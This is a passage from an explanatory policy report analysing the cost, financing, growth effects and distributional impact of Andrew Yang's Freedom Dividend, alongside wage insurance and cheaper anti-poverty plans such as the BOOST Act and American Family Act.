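|---|---|---|---|
| No job | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $28,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $34,000 |
| $34,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $37,000 |
| $40,000 | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |

If wage insurance covers half the gap between an old wage of $40,000 and a new wage W, the worker's total income is W + ½(40,000 − W), or 20,000 + ½W. This is the same as under a negative income tax with a $20,000 guarantee and a 50 percent phase-out rate, except that a person without a job gets nothing. Wage insurance starts when someone takes a job, which is when unemployment benefits stop.

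The insurance may lead people to settle for worse jobs. The $34,000 job pays $6,000 more than the $28,000 one, but the machinist keeps only $3,000 of the difference while the insurance lasts. A worker who takes the first offer might be stuck with low pay when the payments end.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested wage insurance using Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers displaced by trade. Everyone in the programme could get training and extended unemployment benefits. Only workers who were at least 50 when they found a new job could also get wage insurance, which did not require training. They compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. The study followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms, using records from 2007 to 2014.

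*Wage Insurance* (New York Fed, 2024), a summary by the researchers, reports that eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the difference disappeared after four years. Eligible workers earned about $18,000 (26 percent) more over those four years, not counting the insurance payments. Most of the gain came from finding work sooner, and there was no sign that their new jobs were worse. The extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits covered the whole cost of the programme.

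These are impressive results for a cheap policy, but the workers were still much worse off than before. Judging from the figures, people just too young for the insurance earned roughly $69,000 over the four years, less than 40 percent of what their old jobs would have paid. The insurance made up about a sixth of the loss.

The study also has limits as a guide to automation. It measures the effect on people around 50, most of whom had spent a long time with one employer. The comparison group was in a programme that required training, so some of the benefit may have come from not having to take a course before going back to work. If wage insurance covered everyone, employers might offer lower wages because the government would make up part of the difference. Wage insurance also only helps people who find another job, so if Yang's forecast came true and a third of workers could not, most of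 them would get nothing.

Deciding who qualifies is another problem. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the Department of Labor had to certify that workers had lost their jobs because of trade. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concluded that the programme had failed to reach many of the people it was meant to help. Showing that AI caused a particular layoff would probably be even harder, since a firm that dismisses its clerks may also have lost customers. Insuring everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason, would avoid this problem but cost more. Most countries instead require severance pay, which IZA World of Labor's *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?* describes as insurance on a fixed schedule. Severance pay is simpler to run, but it pays the same to someone who finds an equally good job and someone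 whose earnings never recover.

In a poll reported by Fortune (2026), workers supported wage insurance. Fortune summed up their wishes as "help navigating the transition, not a check to sit it out". In October 2026 four Democratic senators, led by Ron Wyden of Oregon, introduced a bill that would pay people displaced by technology up to 26 extra weeks of "Transition Wages" while they retrained. It would also extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, and create an allowance for gig workers and others the present system leaves out. According to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Senate. Transition Wages look more like the training and extended benefits that Hyman and colleagues' comparison group received than like wage insurance. Hyman and colleagues'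 results suggest that, at least for older workers, paying people to go back to work is the better use of the money.

### Self-reliance and the size of the state

Some conservatives also oppose targeted help for displaced workers. Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Solon wrote that earlier safety nets had done little for people changing jobs and had raised costs for everyone else. They thought new ones could "idle millions of workers".

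A payment with no conditions worries them and their allies even more. In *Andrew Yang's Dependency Dividend*, Mitchell (2019) called Yang's plan "a recipe for bigger government and more dependency". He thought a VAT would be a catastrophic mistake because it would give Washington a powerful new source of revenue. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, told Jacobson that people might not quit at once, but the money would be a great relief from the need to find a job. He also objected to paying people who didn't need it: "No sensible philanthropist would spend money so indiscriminately."

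Part of this objection is a prediction that people will work less, which experiments can test. The rest is a moral view that adults should support themselves if they can, and a suspicion that governments with more revenue will find more ways to spend it, neither of which an experiment would settle.

Friedman's followers reply that the United States already supports people who don't work, in a way that penalises them for starting. In Ben Mitchell's *The "Freedom Dividend"* (2019), a news article on Yang's plan, Michael Tanner of the libertarian Cato Institute preferred a UBI to the current system because it would remove bureaucracy and disincentives to work. The political scientist Charles Murray, another supporter on the right, would replace existing programmes with a grant that starts to shrink only when a person's income passes $25,000. Recipients could spend the money as they liked, and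 officials would have less say in their lives.

The reply was stronger in Friedman's day than it is now. Hoynes and Rothstein cite research showing that, with the earned income tax credit, combined marginal tax rates are negative for the lowest earners and only modest for those who earn more. Few families now draw both cash welfare and housing aid, so fewer lose several benefits at once. The poverty trap is therefore much milder than Mankiw's figure of 76 percent suggests.

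The reply also works only for a payment that replaces other programmes, which is the version Greenstein thought would hurt the poor. Tanner himself rejected the Freedom Dividend because Yang kept many existing programmes and raised taxes to pay for the rest. Keeping those programmes protects people who need more than $1,000 a month, but it makes the plan larger and leaves it open to Dan Mitchell's objection.

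## Whether the Freedom Dividend could be paid for

Yang's plan kept Social Security, Medicare and several other programmes, which left a large bill. His campaign said that four sources of money would cover it. The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group that generally favours low and simple taxes, checked the sums in 2019. In *Does Andrew Yang's "Freedom Dividend" Proposal Add Up?*, Pomerleau estimated that the plan's funding would cover slightly less than half its cost, adding about $1.5 trillion a year to the federal deficit.

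### The two budgets

The table sets the campaign's figures beside the Tax Foundation's, in billions of dollars a year.

| | Yang's campaign | Pomerleau |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | About 2,000 | 2,800 |
| 10 percent VAT | 800 | 952 |
| No cap on earnings subject to Social Security tax | No figure | 129 |
| Carbon tax of $40 a metric ton | No figure | 124 |
| Tax on financial transactions | No figure | 78 |
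| Capital gains taxed like other income | No figure | 7 |
| **All new taxes** | 800 plus the unnamed amounts | 1,291 |
| Savings on benefits | 500–600 | 151 |
| Savings on health care, prisons and homelessness | 100–200 or more | Not counted |
| Revenue from a larger or smaller economy | +800–900 | −124 |
| **Shortfall** | None | 1,482 |

Giving $12,000 a year to each of about 236 million adult citizens would have cost $2.8 trillion gross. Yang's $2 trillion would have paid only about 167 million people.

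The campaign's own figures for benefits, public services, the VAT and growth total $2.2 trillion to $2.5 trillion. That leaves $300 billion to $600 billion of the true cost for the smaller taxes to cover, and Pomerleau expected those to raise $338 billion. So the plan would have come close to balancing if the campaign's other figures had been right.

Yang was not far wrong about the VAT. Pomerleau assumed a tax on all goods and services, a base worth about 66 percent of GDP, or $14 trillion. A 10 percent tax on that base would raise $1.4 trillion, or $1.2 trillion after allowing for the 15 percent that he expected to go unpaid. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because firms that pay VAT have less left for wages and profits, so income and payroll taxes bring in less.

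Yang had promised to exempt groceries and clothing from the VAT, but the Tax Foundation's estimate does not include this exemption. If those goods made up a tenth of taxed spending, exempting them would reduce revenue by about $95 billion a year. The VAT would then raise about $857 billion, close to the campaign's figure, and the shortfall would be nearly $1.6 trillion.

The gap on benefits is larger. The campaign counted all the money it said the government spent on welfare, disability and similar programmes. But under Yang's rules, people would have had to give up benefits from only four of these programmes to receive the dividend, including food stamps and Supplemental Security Income, and they would have kept their disability insurance.

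For each person, the government saves the smaller of the benefit and the dividend. It saves $700 a month when someone with a $700 benefit switches to the dividend, and $1,000 when someone with a $1,100 benefit keeps it and forgoes the dividend. Total savings cannot exceed the cost of the four programmes. Pomerleau took his figure of $151 billion from the UBI Center, a research group that studies basic income plans.

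The campaign expected to save about $100 billion to $200 billion on public services, or 10 to 20 percent of the roughly $1 trillion that it said the country spent on health care, prisons, homelessness services and the like. The Yang 2020 website cited studies in which a dollar given to a poor parent led to as much as $7 in savings and growth. That figure was the top of the range, and most of the dividend would have gone to people who were not poor parents. Some savings are plausible, but a budget could not safely have counted on $200 billion.

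The Tax Foundation was generous about the smaller taxes. It counted all of the carbon tax revenue toward the dividend, although Yang had promised only part of it.

Supporters of a UBI reached similar results. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) reported that Max Ghenis of the UBI Center found a shortfall of $1.4 trillion a year, when the federal deficit was just over $800 billion. The two estimates are not fully independent, since Ghenis also helped the Tax Foundation with its analysis. But he had no obvious reason to make a UBI look expensive, and he also doubted the growth claim.

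### A version that balances

Pomerleau made the plan balance by cutting the dividend to $750 a month and raising the VAT to 22 percent, slightly above the European average of 20 percent.

| Billions of dollars a year | $1,000 a month, 10% VAT | $750 a month, 22% VAT |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | 2,800 | 2,100 |
| VAT | 952 | 1,904 |
| Other new taxes | 338 | 314 |
| Savings on benefits | 151 | 144 |
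| Revenue lost to a smaller economy | 124 | 275 |
| Shortfall | 1,482 | 13 |

The extra 12 points of VAT bring in another $952 billion. But the higher tax also weakens the incentive to work, which reduces revenue by a further $151 billion, and it cuts the yield of the other new taxes by $24 billion. Each extra point therefore raises about $65 billion on net. At that rate, keeping the dividend at $1,000 would take a VAT of about 33 percent, higher than any in Europe, and more if the yield of each point kept falling.

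Ghenis proposed keeping the deficit unchanged with a much smaller payment of $471 a month.

### The claim about growth

The two budgets differ most on growth. The campaign expected the dividend to grow the economy, whereas the Tax Foundation expected the plan to shrink it.

Yang's figure for extra tax revenue came from a 2017 Roosevelt Institute study by Nikiforos, Steinbaum and Zezza, *Modeling the Macroeconomic Effects of a Universal Basic Income*. They used a model from the Levy Economics Institute in which total spending determines how much the economy produces. In the model, households with more money buy more, so firms hire more workers, who then buy more too.

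The results are for a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult, compared with a forecast without the payment. They depend on where the government gets the money.

| How the government pays | GDP after eight years |
|---|---|
| It borrows everything | 12.56% higher |
| It taxes households, and all households spend alike | No change |
| It taxes households, and poorer ones spend more of each extra dollar | 2.62% higher |

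Yang used the growth estimate for a payment financed by borrowing. His $2.5 trillion is 12.56 percent of an economy of about $20 trillion. *Universal Basic Income Could Grow the U.S. Economy by an Extra 12.5%* (Morris, 2017) reported that estimate alongside a much lower one for a payment financed by taxes.

In the simplest tax-financed case, the economy does not change, because the government takes from households exactly what it gives them. The researchers then assumed that a household in the poorest fifth spends 90 cents of an extra dollar and one in the top 1 percent spends 30 cents. Moving $100 from the rich household to the poor one therefore raises spending by $60, and the economy grows a little.

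A plan that relies on a VAT cannot also count the growth that comes from borrowing. In its answer on inflation, the campaign said the dividend would hardly change the amount of money in the economy because a VAT would pay for it, which contradicts the growth claim. The example of the Missouri town that gains $60 million a year has the same flaw, because the town's residents would also pay the VAT.

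Federal taxes were about 17 percent of GDP at the time, and Yang's new taxes would have brought them to about 23 percent. At that rate, growth of 2.62 percent would have added about $120 billion a year in revenue. Even the full 12.56 percent would have added less than $600 billion, so the campaign's figure is too high on its own assumptions.

The 2.62 percent figure is probably too high for a VAT as well. Nikiforos and colleagues assumed no extra tax on the poorest two-fifths of households and a 35-percentage-point increase in the average tax rate of the top 1 percent. A VAT charges everyone who buys taxed goods, so it moves less money from people who save to people who spend.

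The study also assumed that the economy had plenty of idle capacity. GDP in 2016 was 14 percent below what official forecasters had expected ten years earlier, and the researchers took this to mean that firms could produce much more if customers had the money. If firms were already producing near capacity, extra spending would mostly raise prices, and the researchers accepted that their results would then be quite different. They also assumed that neither the payments nor the taxes would lead anyone to work less, though they noted that the payments would be larger than any tried before.

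Some of these assumptions were reasonable in 2017 but harder to defend by the 2020 campaign, when unemployment was below 4 percent. The campaign also overstated the study's findings when it said that a UBI would make the economy grow by 12 percent "continuously". In the study, growth returns to its usual rate within eight years and the economy stays larger.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, modelled a payment half the size of the Freedom Dividend. According to its *Income Support*, borrowing to pay every adult $6,000 a year would make GDP 6.1 percent smaller by 2027 and 9.3 percent smaller by 2032. The Roosevelt study had found that the same plan would make GDP up to 6.8 percent larger.

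The Wharton economists assumed that the economy already produces about as much as its workers and equipment allow. Under that assumption, people with more money choose to work less, and government borrowing leaves less of savers' money for firms to invest. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Effect on Households of Different Methods of Financing a UBI* (2018) adds a version funded by an extra payroll tax of 11.25 percent. In that version, GDP falls by only 1.7 percent because the government does not borrow and the tax takes back much of the money that would have allowed people to work less.

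Whether a dividend financed by borrowing would expand or shrink the economy depends largely on how many workers and machines are idle, so the effect would change from year to year. A permanent payment would have to work in good years as well as bad ones. Estimates for a tax-financed plan vary much less, from growth of 2.62 percent to a loss of a few percent, and in none of them does growth come close to filling a $1.5 trillion gap.

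### Whether gross cost misleads

Karl Widerquist, a political philosopher who favours a UBI, thinks most estimates of its cost are meaningless. In his example, the government already moves $1 from Havemore to Haveless. Taking another dollar from Havemore and giving it back doubles the gross cost but leaves Havemore no worse off.

Widerquist (2017), in *The Cost of Basic Income*, estimated the net cost of a UBI of $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child, combined with a 50 percent tax on other income up to each household's break-even point. The gross cost is $3.415 trillion a year, and the net cost is $539 billion, about 3 percent of GDP. The average household that gains has about two people and earns about $27,000. It pays about $13,500 of the new tax and ends up nearly $9,000 better off. A larger payment raises the net cost steeply because more households gain and each gains more. At $20,000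 per adult and $10,000 per child, the net cost is $1.816 trillion.

This is a good answer to people who treat the gross cost as the burden on taxpayers. Widerquist gave the example of Greenstein, who compared the $3 trillion cost of a $10,000 payment with federal revenue. Kearney and Mogstad similarly wrote that paying every adult $10,000 would take well over half of the federal budget.

It doesn't answer the Tax Foundation, which had already subtracted the new taxes. Suppose each of a country's three adults receives $12,000 and pays a 10 percent VAT on everything they buy.

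| Spending before VAT | Dividend | VAT | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 | +$10,000 |
| $50,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | +$7,000 |
| $200,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 | −$8,000 |
| **Total** | $36,000 | $27,000 | $9,000 unfunded |

The gross cost is $36,000. The net cost, which is what the two gainers receive after tax, is $17,000. The big spender contributes $8,000 after receiving the dividend, which leaves a shortfall of $9,000. Subtracting the total tax of $27,000 from the gross cost gives the same shortfall. Net cost shows who bears the burden, but it doesn't change the size of the shortfall.

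Yang's 10 percent VAT would take back much less of the payment than Widerquist's 50 percent tax. An adult would have to spend $120,000 a year on taxed goods and services to break even, so most adults would come out ahead. The net cost of Yang's plan would therefore be far more than Widerquist's $539 billion, and at least as much as the new taxes fail to cover.

Widerquist's low net cost also comes with high marginal tax rates. A worker who already pays 12 percent in income tax and 7.65 percent in payroll tax would lose about 70 cents of each extra dollar once Widerquist's 50 percent tax was added. He correctly points out that the worker's total tax bill, after subtracting the UBI, would still be lower than before, but the worker's decision to take an extra shift depends on the 70 cents. He suggests that a real plan would cut some of these workers' existing taxes and admits that this would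 cost money. His estimate leaves out that cost, any savings from programmes that a UBI would replace, and any change in how much people work.

### What might happen over decades

The Tax Foundation expected Yang's taxes to raise the average marginal tax rate on work by 8.6 percentage points and reduce output by 3 percent in the long run. These estimates cover only the effects of the taxes. A payment for life may also change how much people save, whether they go to college, and how much parents invest in their children.

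In *Universal Basic Income*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2024, Daruich and Fernández (2022) built a model that includes these effects. Parents in the model choose how much to spend on their children's skills and how much money to give them when they grow up. The children then decide whether to go to college, how much to work and how much to save. The researchers checked the model against evidence from American lottery winners, whose yearly earnings fell by an average of $2.34 for every $100 they won. In the model, earnings fell by $1.92 to $2.20.

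They then simulated giving every adult the equivalent of Yang's $1,000 a month. If the government pays for it by taxing work, the average marginal tax rate on earnings has to rise by 28.6 percentage points at once and another 6.1 points over time, from about a third to about two-thirds. Once the economy has adjusted, GDP is 19.9 percent lower and the stock of buildings and equipment is 26.9 percent lower.

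A higher tax on earnings reduces the payoff from skills, so parents spend 11.5 percent less on developing their children's skills and fewer children go to college. People also save less, partly because the UBI protects them if they lose their income. Lower pay and capital income reduce tax revenue, so the tax rate has to rise again. By the study's measure of welfare, expressed as a percentage of lifetime consumption, adults at the time lose 6 percent on average and people born much later lose about 22 percent.

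These numbers depend heavily on how strongly people respond to taxes. With a weaker response, also within the range economists use, the loss falls to about 2 percent for current adults and 12 percent for later generations.

They also apply to a tax on earnings, while Yang proposed a tax on consumption. Daruich and Fernández also tested a consumption tax and found much better results.

| Long-run change | Tax on earnings | Tax on consumption |
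|---|---|---|
| Output | −19.9% | −7.3% |
| Hours worked | −21.3% | −10.1% |
| Parents' spending on children's skills | −11.5% | +7.4% |
| Welfare of people who are adults when it starts | −6.0% | +1.5% |
| Welfare of people born much later | −22.3% | +7.0% |

The consumption tax would have to rise by 36 percentage points at first and 38 later, nearly four times Yang's VAT. Those figures are close to the 33 percent implied by the Tax Foundation's figures. The two methods have little in common, but both suggest that a $1,000 dividend would need a consumption tax of more than 30 percent if that tax had to cover most of the cost.

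The researchers concluded that the welfare gains in this model come from taxing consumption instead of work, not from the UBI itself. When they raised the consumption tax by the same 38 points but used the money to cut taxes on earnings, average welfare rose by 2.8 percent for current adults and 14.4 percent in the long run, about twice as much as with the UBI.

*The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (Luduvice, 2019) also models a payment inspired by Yang's, financed by a consumption tax. The tax rises from 4.3 to 23.6 percent, output falls by 7.8 percent, and the share of people with a job drops from 78.0 to 72.6 percent. Welfare still rises by 3.9 percent, because people have more free time and better protection against bad luck. The tax is lower than in the other study mainly because Luduvice abolishes food stamps, cash welfare and the earned income tax credit,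 and gives $12,000 to each household instead of each adult, which is half of what Yang promised a couple.

Both studies of a consumption tax find gains on average, even though the economy shrinks. These results count against the campaign's claim that the dividend would make the economy larger and so help to pay for itself. But the average gains mean the economist Gustavo Ventura put it too strongly when he told Blei that recent work shows a UBI is "generically a bad idea". Ventura worked on the model by Guner and colleagues, in which a UBI did little good.

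These long-run models are of little help in predicting the first few years. Jain Family Institute's *A Critical Review of Macroeconomic Models for Guaranteed Income* (2022) warns that such models do not show how a guaranteed income would affect inflation at the start. If the government sent out the money before it collected the taxes, prices could jump in a way the long-run estimates miss.

### The cost in 2026

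A dividend with the same buying power as in 2019 would now be about $15,000 a year. If the number of adult citizens has grown by about 4 percent since then, there are now roughly 245 million of them, and the gross cost would be about $3.7 trillion a year, compared with $2.8 trillion in 2019.

Yang's taxes would also raise more now. The economy is about 50 percent larger in dollar terms than it was in 2019, and if revenue from the taxes had grown at the same rate, they would raise about $1.9 trillion. Adjusting the rest of the Tax Foundation's budget for the plan in the same rough way, with benefits rising in line with prices, leaves a shortfall of about $1.7 trillion. That would nearly double the federal deficit, which according to the Treasury was about $1.8 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, more than twice what it was in 2018.

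Keeping the payment at $1,000 a month would cut the gross cost to $2.9 trillion and the shortfall to about $1 trillion, but each payment would buy a fifth less than it did when Yang proposed it. Either way, the plan would cost a smaller share of GDP than it used to. Paying every adult citizen the 2019 dividend would have cost 13 percent of GDP, and paying the equivalent amount in 2026 would cost 11 to 12 percent.

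## Whether the better-off would gain most

The Freedom Dividend would leave $1.5 trillion a year unfunded, so most people would come out ahead at first. Critics said that rich people would get a cheque they don't need, that a VAT would fall hardest on the poor, and that people on benefits would gain least because they would have to give those benefits up.

### The cheque to the rich

Jacobson pointed out that under Yang's plan, a struggling single parent would get the same $1,000 a month as Bill Gates. Mankiw used two plans to show that this does no harm if taxes take the money back from people like Gates. Under a VAT, whether that happens depends on how much they spend.

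Yang 2020 considered its break-even point of $120,000 in annual spending cautious because it assumes that the VAT applies to everything a person buys and that firms pass the full tax on to customers. The table uses the same assumptions and leaves out Yang's smaller taxes. It also includes the version Pomerleau designed to pay for itself, with a $9,000 dividend and a 22 percent VAT.

| One adult's yearly spending before VAT | $12,000 dividend, 10% VAT | $9,000 dividend, 22% VAT |
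|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | +$10,000 | +$4,600 |
| $40,000 | +$8,000 | +$200 |
| $60,000 | +$6,000 | −$4,200 |
| $120,000 | $0 | −$17,400 |
| $1,000,000 | −$88,000 | −$211,000 |

Anyone who spends like a millionaire would lose under both versions, but under Yang's own figures many comfortable people would gain. Someone who earns $200,000 and spends $100,000 would gain $2,000, and a couple who spend $150,000 would gain $9,000. Yang's other taxes would have cancelled some of these gains. In 2019 the Social Security tax applied only to the first $132,900 of pay, and removing that cap would have cost the person earning $200,000 about $4,200 a year.

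Better-off people would gain because the government would be borrowing. The unfunded part of the plan comes to about $6,300 a year for each adult citizen, more than half of the dividend. Higher taxes or lower government spending would eventually have to cover that, and the $120,000 figure does not account for it.

In the balanced version, the break-even point falls to about $41,000 ($9,000 divided by 22 percent). It would be about $36,000 if the payment stayed at the full $12,000 and the VAT rose to about 33 percent. A full-time worker who earns the median wage of about $1,000 a week and lives alone has perhaps $43,000 left after income and payroll taxes. If the worker spends all of it, they would gain about $7,000 a year under Yang's figures and lose about $400 under the balanced version.

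The complaint about Gates's cheque therefore fails, since Gates would pay many times that amount in tax. The campaign's reply was also misleading. According to Ben Mitchell's article, Yang's spokesman said the plan would raise the spending power of the bottom 94 percent of Americans. No plan funded entirely by a VAT could do that for nearly so many people.

### The VAT and the poor

In The Hill's *Universal basic income advocates warn Yang's 'Freedom Dividend' would harm low-income Americans*, Robert Reich, labour secretary under President Clinton, objected that the poor would pay a larger share of their income in VAT than the rich. Jim Pugh, who helped run a group that campaigns for a UBI, said in the same article that higher prices from the VAT would leave some of the most vulnerable people worse off.

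Reich was right about the tax on its own. But a person who spends $20,000 a year would pay $2,000 in VAT and receive a $12,000 dividend. Among citizens who get the dividend on top of their current income, the tax and dividend together are strongly progressive, because everyone receives the same payment and the tax rises with spending.

J.W. Mason, an economist at the Roosevelt Institute, made a more careful version of the argument to Mitchell. He accepted that poor people who received the whole $12,000 would probably come out ahead, but said they would gain less than people who save more of their income. That is true of two people with the same income, but usually not of a poor person and a rich one, because the rich person spends more dollars even after saving a large share. Someone earning $150,000 and spending $80,000 would gain $4,000, less than half of what the person spending $20,000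 would gain.

The VAT takes back part of what the poor receive. If an income tax on high earners funded the same dividend, the person spending $20,000 would keep all $12,000. Mason preferred to tax high incomes, and Reich preferred to tax wealth. But Daruich and Fernández's results suggest that funding a full dividend by taxing earnings would shrink the economy far more than funding it by taxing consumption.

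The Week's *Andrew Yang's UBI problem* cites research that found exemptions like Yang's for groceries and clothing do little to make a VAT less regressive. The campaign also talked about higher rates on luxury goods, which would lower the break-even point for people who buy them.

A VAT hurts poor people who pay it but don't receive the dividend. Non-citizens would be in this position because Yang's plan excluded them, and so would people who kept their existing benefits instead of taking the dividend. A cook without citizenship who spent $25,000 a year on taxed goods would pay up to $2,500 more for them.

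### The choice between benefits and the dividend

The strongest criticism is based on Yang's rule that people must choose between the dividend and certain benefits. People who receive none of those benefits would gain the whole $1,000 a month, while people who do receive them would gain less or nothing. Mason told Mitchell that the plan was "basically saying the grant will be bigger for higher income folks".

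Matt Bruenig, who runs the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, thought the rule was also inconsistent. He told Mitchell that the earned income tax credit and the child tax credit are cash from the government too, paid through the tax office. The choice rule did not list them, so a parent with a low-paid job could apparently keep a tax credit worth several thousand dollars, while a parent with no job would have to give up food stamps.

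The campaign gave conflicting accounts of whether people could receive the dividend on top of Supplemental Security Income. A spokesman told The Hill that they could, but the campaign's website said they would have to choose between the two. Someone who receives $700 a month from that programme would get $700 a month less under the website's version.

### A lone parent with two children

In late 2026, a lone mother with two children and no earnings can get up to $808 a month in food stamps, according to USDA's *SNAP* (2026). Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which replaced AFDC in 1996, pays cash at rates that each state sets. NCCP's *A 50-State Comparison of TANF Benefit Amounts* (2026) puts the maximum for a family of three at $583 a month in the median state, $204 in Arkansas and $1,430 in Minnesota.

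In the median state, the mother could therefore receive $1,391 a month from the two programmes. Cash aid counts as income in calculating food stamps, but she can deduct $217 plus part of her housing costs. If she pays at least about $550 a month for housing, she still gets the full $808 in food stamps.

The campaign's policy text promised regular increases to match the cost of living, so the fair comparison uses a dividend of about $1,250 a month. The table shows how the mother would fare with different benefits, and how a comfortable married couple would fare. It assumes the mother makes the better choice, spends $808 a month on groceries, which would be exempt from the VAT, and spends the rest on taxed goods whose prices rise by the full amount of the tax.

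| Family | Benefits at stake | Better choice | Change before VAT | VAT | Monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone mother, median state, food stamps and TANF | $1,391 | Keep benefits | $0 | $53 | −$53 |
| Lone mother, Mississippi, food stamps and TANF | $1,068 | Dividend | +$182 | $40 | +$142 |
| Lone mother, food stamps only | $808 | Dividend | +$442 | $40 | +$402 |
| Lone mother, no benefits | $0 | Dividend | +$1,250 | $40 | +$1,210 |
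| Couple spending $5,000 a month on taxed goods | $0 | Dividend | +$2,500 | $500 | +$2,000 |

The couple would gain $24,000 a year while the mother in the median state would lose about $640. She would be better off keeping her benefits in 32 states and Washington, D.C., and taking the dividend in the other 18. If the dividend had stayed at $1,000, she would not have gained in any state, because even in Arkansas the two benefits total $1,012.

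But the first row is not typical of poor families. Fewer than 21 percent of families below the poverty line received TANF cash aid in 2023, according to NCCP, and CBPP's *Continued Increases in TANF Benefit Levels Are Critical to Helping Families* reports that recipients often get less than the maximum. A mother who soon finds a job loses the cash aid and is then in roughly the position of the family on food stamps, or better, since the dividend would not shrink as she earned more. TANF also has a time limit and work requirements, so $1,250 a month for life may be worth more to her than $1,391 a month for a few years.

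Santens, the UBI advocate, used these points to defend the choice. He gave the example of a mother of one who received $583 a month and would have gained $417 from the original dividend. He also reported that only two of the 38 clients asked by Kate Miechkowski, a social worker, wanted to keep their benefits. This was an informal survey of one person's clients, but it suggests that people dislike the conditions enough to give something up to avoid them.

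Reich went too far, then, when he told The Hill that no one who gave up benefits for the dividend would be better off, because many would. But the plan would do the least for families that have children, no earnings and the most help today, and it would leave some of them slightly poorer. That result is hard to defend in a plan with a gross cost of $2.8 trillion.

### Two simulations of the whole population

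Two groups of researchers estimated the effect on the whole country, and their results look contradictory. The UBI Center, Max Ghenis's research group, used open-source models of the tax and benefit system and published its code. Santens reported its results for Yang's plan:

- The poorest tenth of people would see their disposable income rise by almost 120 percent, and the richest tenth would lose 4 percent.
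- The number of households below the federal poverty line would fall by 74 percent.
- Overall, 86 percent of people would come out ahead. Among people with incomes under $25,000 the figure was 90 percent, and most of the others were non-citizens.

Ghenis also found that the median person's disposable income would rise by over 20 percent, according to BIEN. In response to these results, The Week corrected its article, which had suggested that many or all welfare recipients would gain nothing. But the results are for a plan that would add $1.4 trillion a year to the deficit, so the estimated gains leave out about half of the plan's cost.

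Hartley and Garfinkel (2020), of Columbia University's Center on Poverty and Social Policy, came to a less favourable conclusion in *Comparing Recent Income Maintenance Proposals*. They used a large government survey of household incomes from 2013 to 2015, updated to the 2020 tax rules, and assumed that each family would choose the dividend or its benefits, whichever was larger. They included a 10 percent VAT and a carbon tax of $42 a ton in the dividend's funding.

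They agreed with the UBI Center that the plan would redistribute money downwards. Only families in the top 10 to 30 percent of incomes would pay more than they received, and the poverty rate would fall to about 7 or 8 percent. But the Freedom Dividend would reduce child poverty less than either of two much cheaper plans, and deep child poverty, which means living on less than half the poverty line, would rise.

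Part of the difference is that the UBI Center's headline numbers cover everyone. A plan that pays only adults can lift many single people and couples out of poverty while doing little for a lone parent with three children, who gets one payment for four people.

The two groups also differed on which benefits people would lose. Pomerleau, using the UBI Center's figures, assumed that people would have to choose between the dividend and only four programmes. Hartley and Garfinkel counted cash, food, disability, housing and energy aid. They were too harsh on Yang's plan here, because he had said that people could keep housing aid on top of the dividend. Suppose the mother on food stamps also has a housing voucher worth $900 a month. Under Yang's rules, she takes the dividend and gains $442 before VAT. Under Hartley and Garfinkel's assumptions, she would have to give up $1,708 in benefits to take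 the dividend, so she keeps her benefits and gains nothing.

Another difference is that Hartley and Garfinkel corrected for the benefits people often fail to report in surveys, which raises their estimate of what poor families stand to lose. They also used the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which counts taxes and non-cash benefits and subtracts essential expenses, whereas the UBI Center's 74 percent refers to the federal poverty line.

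Hartley and Garfinkel blamed the rise in deep child poverty on the lack of payments for children and on the plan's financing, especially the loss of benefits. But if every family takes the larger of the dividend and its existing benefits, losing benefits cannot make it poorer. The extra deep poverty must come from the VAT and the carbon tax, which fall on families who gain little or nothing from the dividend, including those whose parents are not citizens, so the problem is easier to fix than it looks.

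Both simulations mostly calculate what people would gain or lose at their present earnings. If people worked less, the government would have less to redistribute and some families' incomes would fall.

### Cheaper ways to reduce poverty

The two cheaper plans that Hartley and Garfinkel tested were bills before Congress. The BOOST Act, from Representative Rashida Tlaib of Michigan, offered a tax credit to adults with low and middle incomes, whether or not they worked. The 2019 version would have given a single person $3,000 a year, phasing out between $30,000 and $50,000 of income, and a married couple $6,000, phasing out between $60,000 and $100,000. The credit is a negative income tax that phases out at a rate of 15 percent, starting only at a middling income. ITEP (2019), a research group that studies taxes, estimated that it would help 153 million adults.

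The American Family Act was a child allowance in the form of a larger child tax credit. The credit paid $3,600 a year for a child under six and $3,000 for an older one, and parents no longer needed earnings to get it. It shrank only for families with high incomes.

| | Freedom Dividend | BOOST Act | American Family Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $2.8 trillion | $380 billion | $91 billion |
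| Poverty rate afterwards | 7–8% | 7–8% | Just under 12% |
| Deep poverty rate afterwards | About 2.5% | About 2.5% | Under 4% |
| Reduction in child poverty | Smallest | Much larger | Larger |
| Monthly gain for the lone mother in the median state, before new taxes | $0 | $250 | $550, if one child is under six |

The BOOST Act would reduce poverty nearly as much as the Freedom Dividend at about a seventh of the cost. The last row, which uses the amounts in the 2019 bills, shows part of the reason. The mother would receive the BOOST payment on top of her benefits but would gain nothing from the Freedom Dividend. Hartley and Garfinkel found that, for the same reason, the BOOST Act would do more for the poorest tenth of families, although it would pay each adult only a quarter as much.

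The comparison somewhat favors the two cheaper plans. Neither bill specified a funding source, so Hartley and Garfinkel assumed a proportional rise in federal income tax rates, which would cost poor families almost nothing. They acknowledged that both bills would reduce poverty less if funded by taxes as regressive as Yang's.

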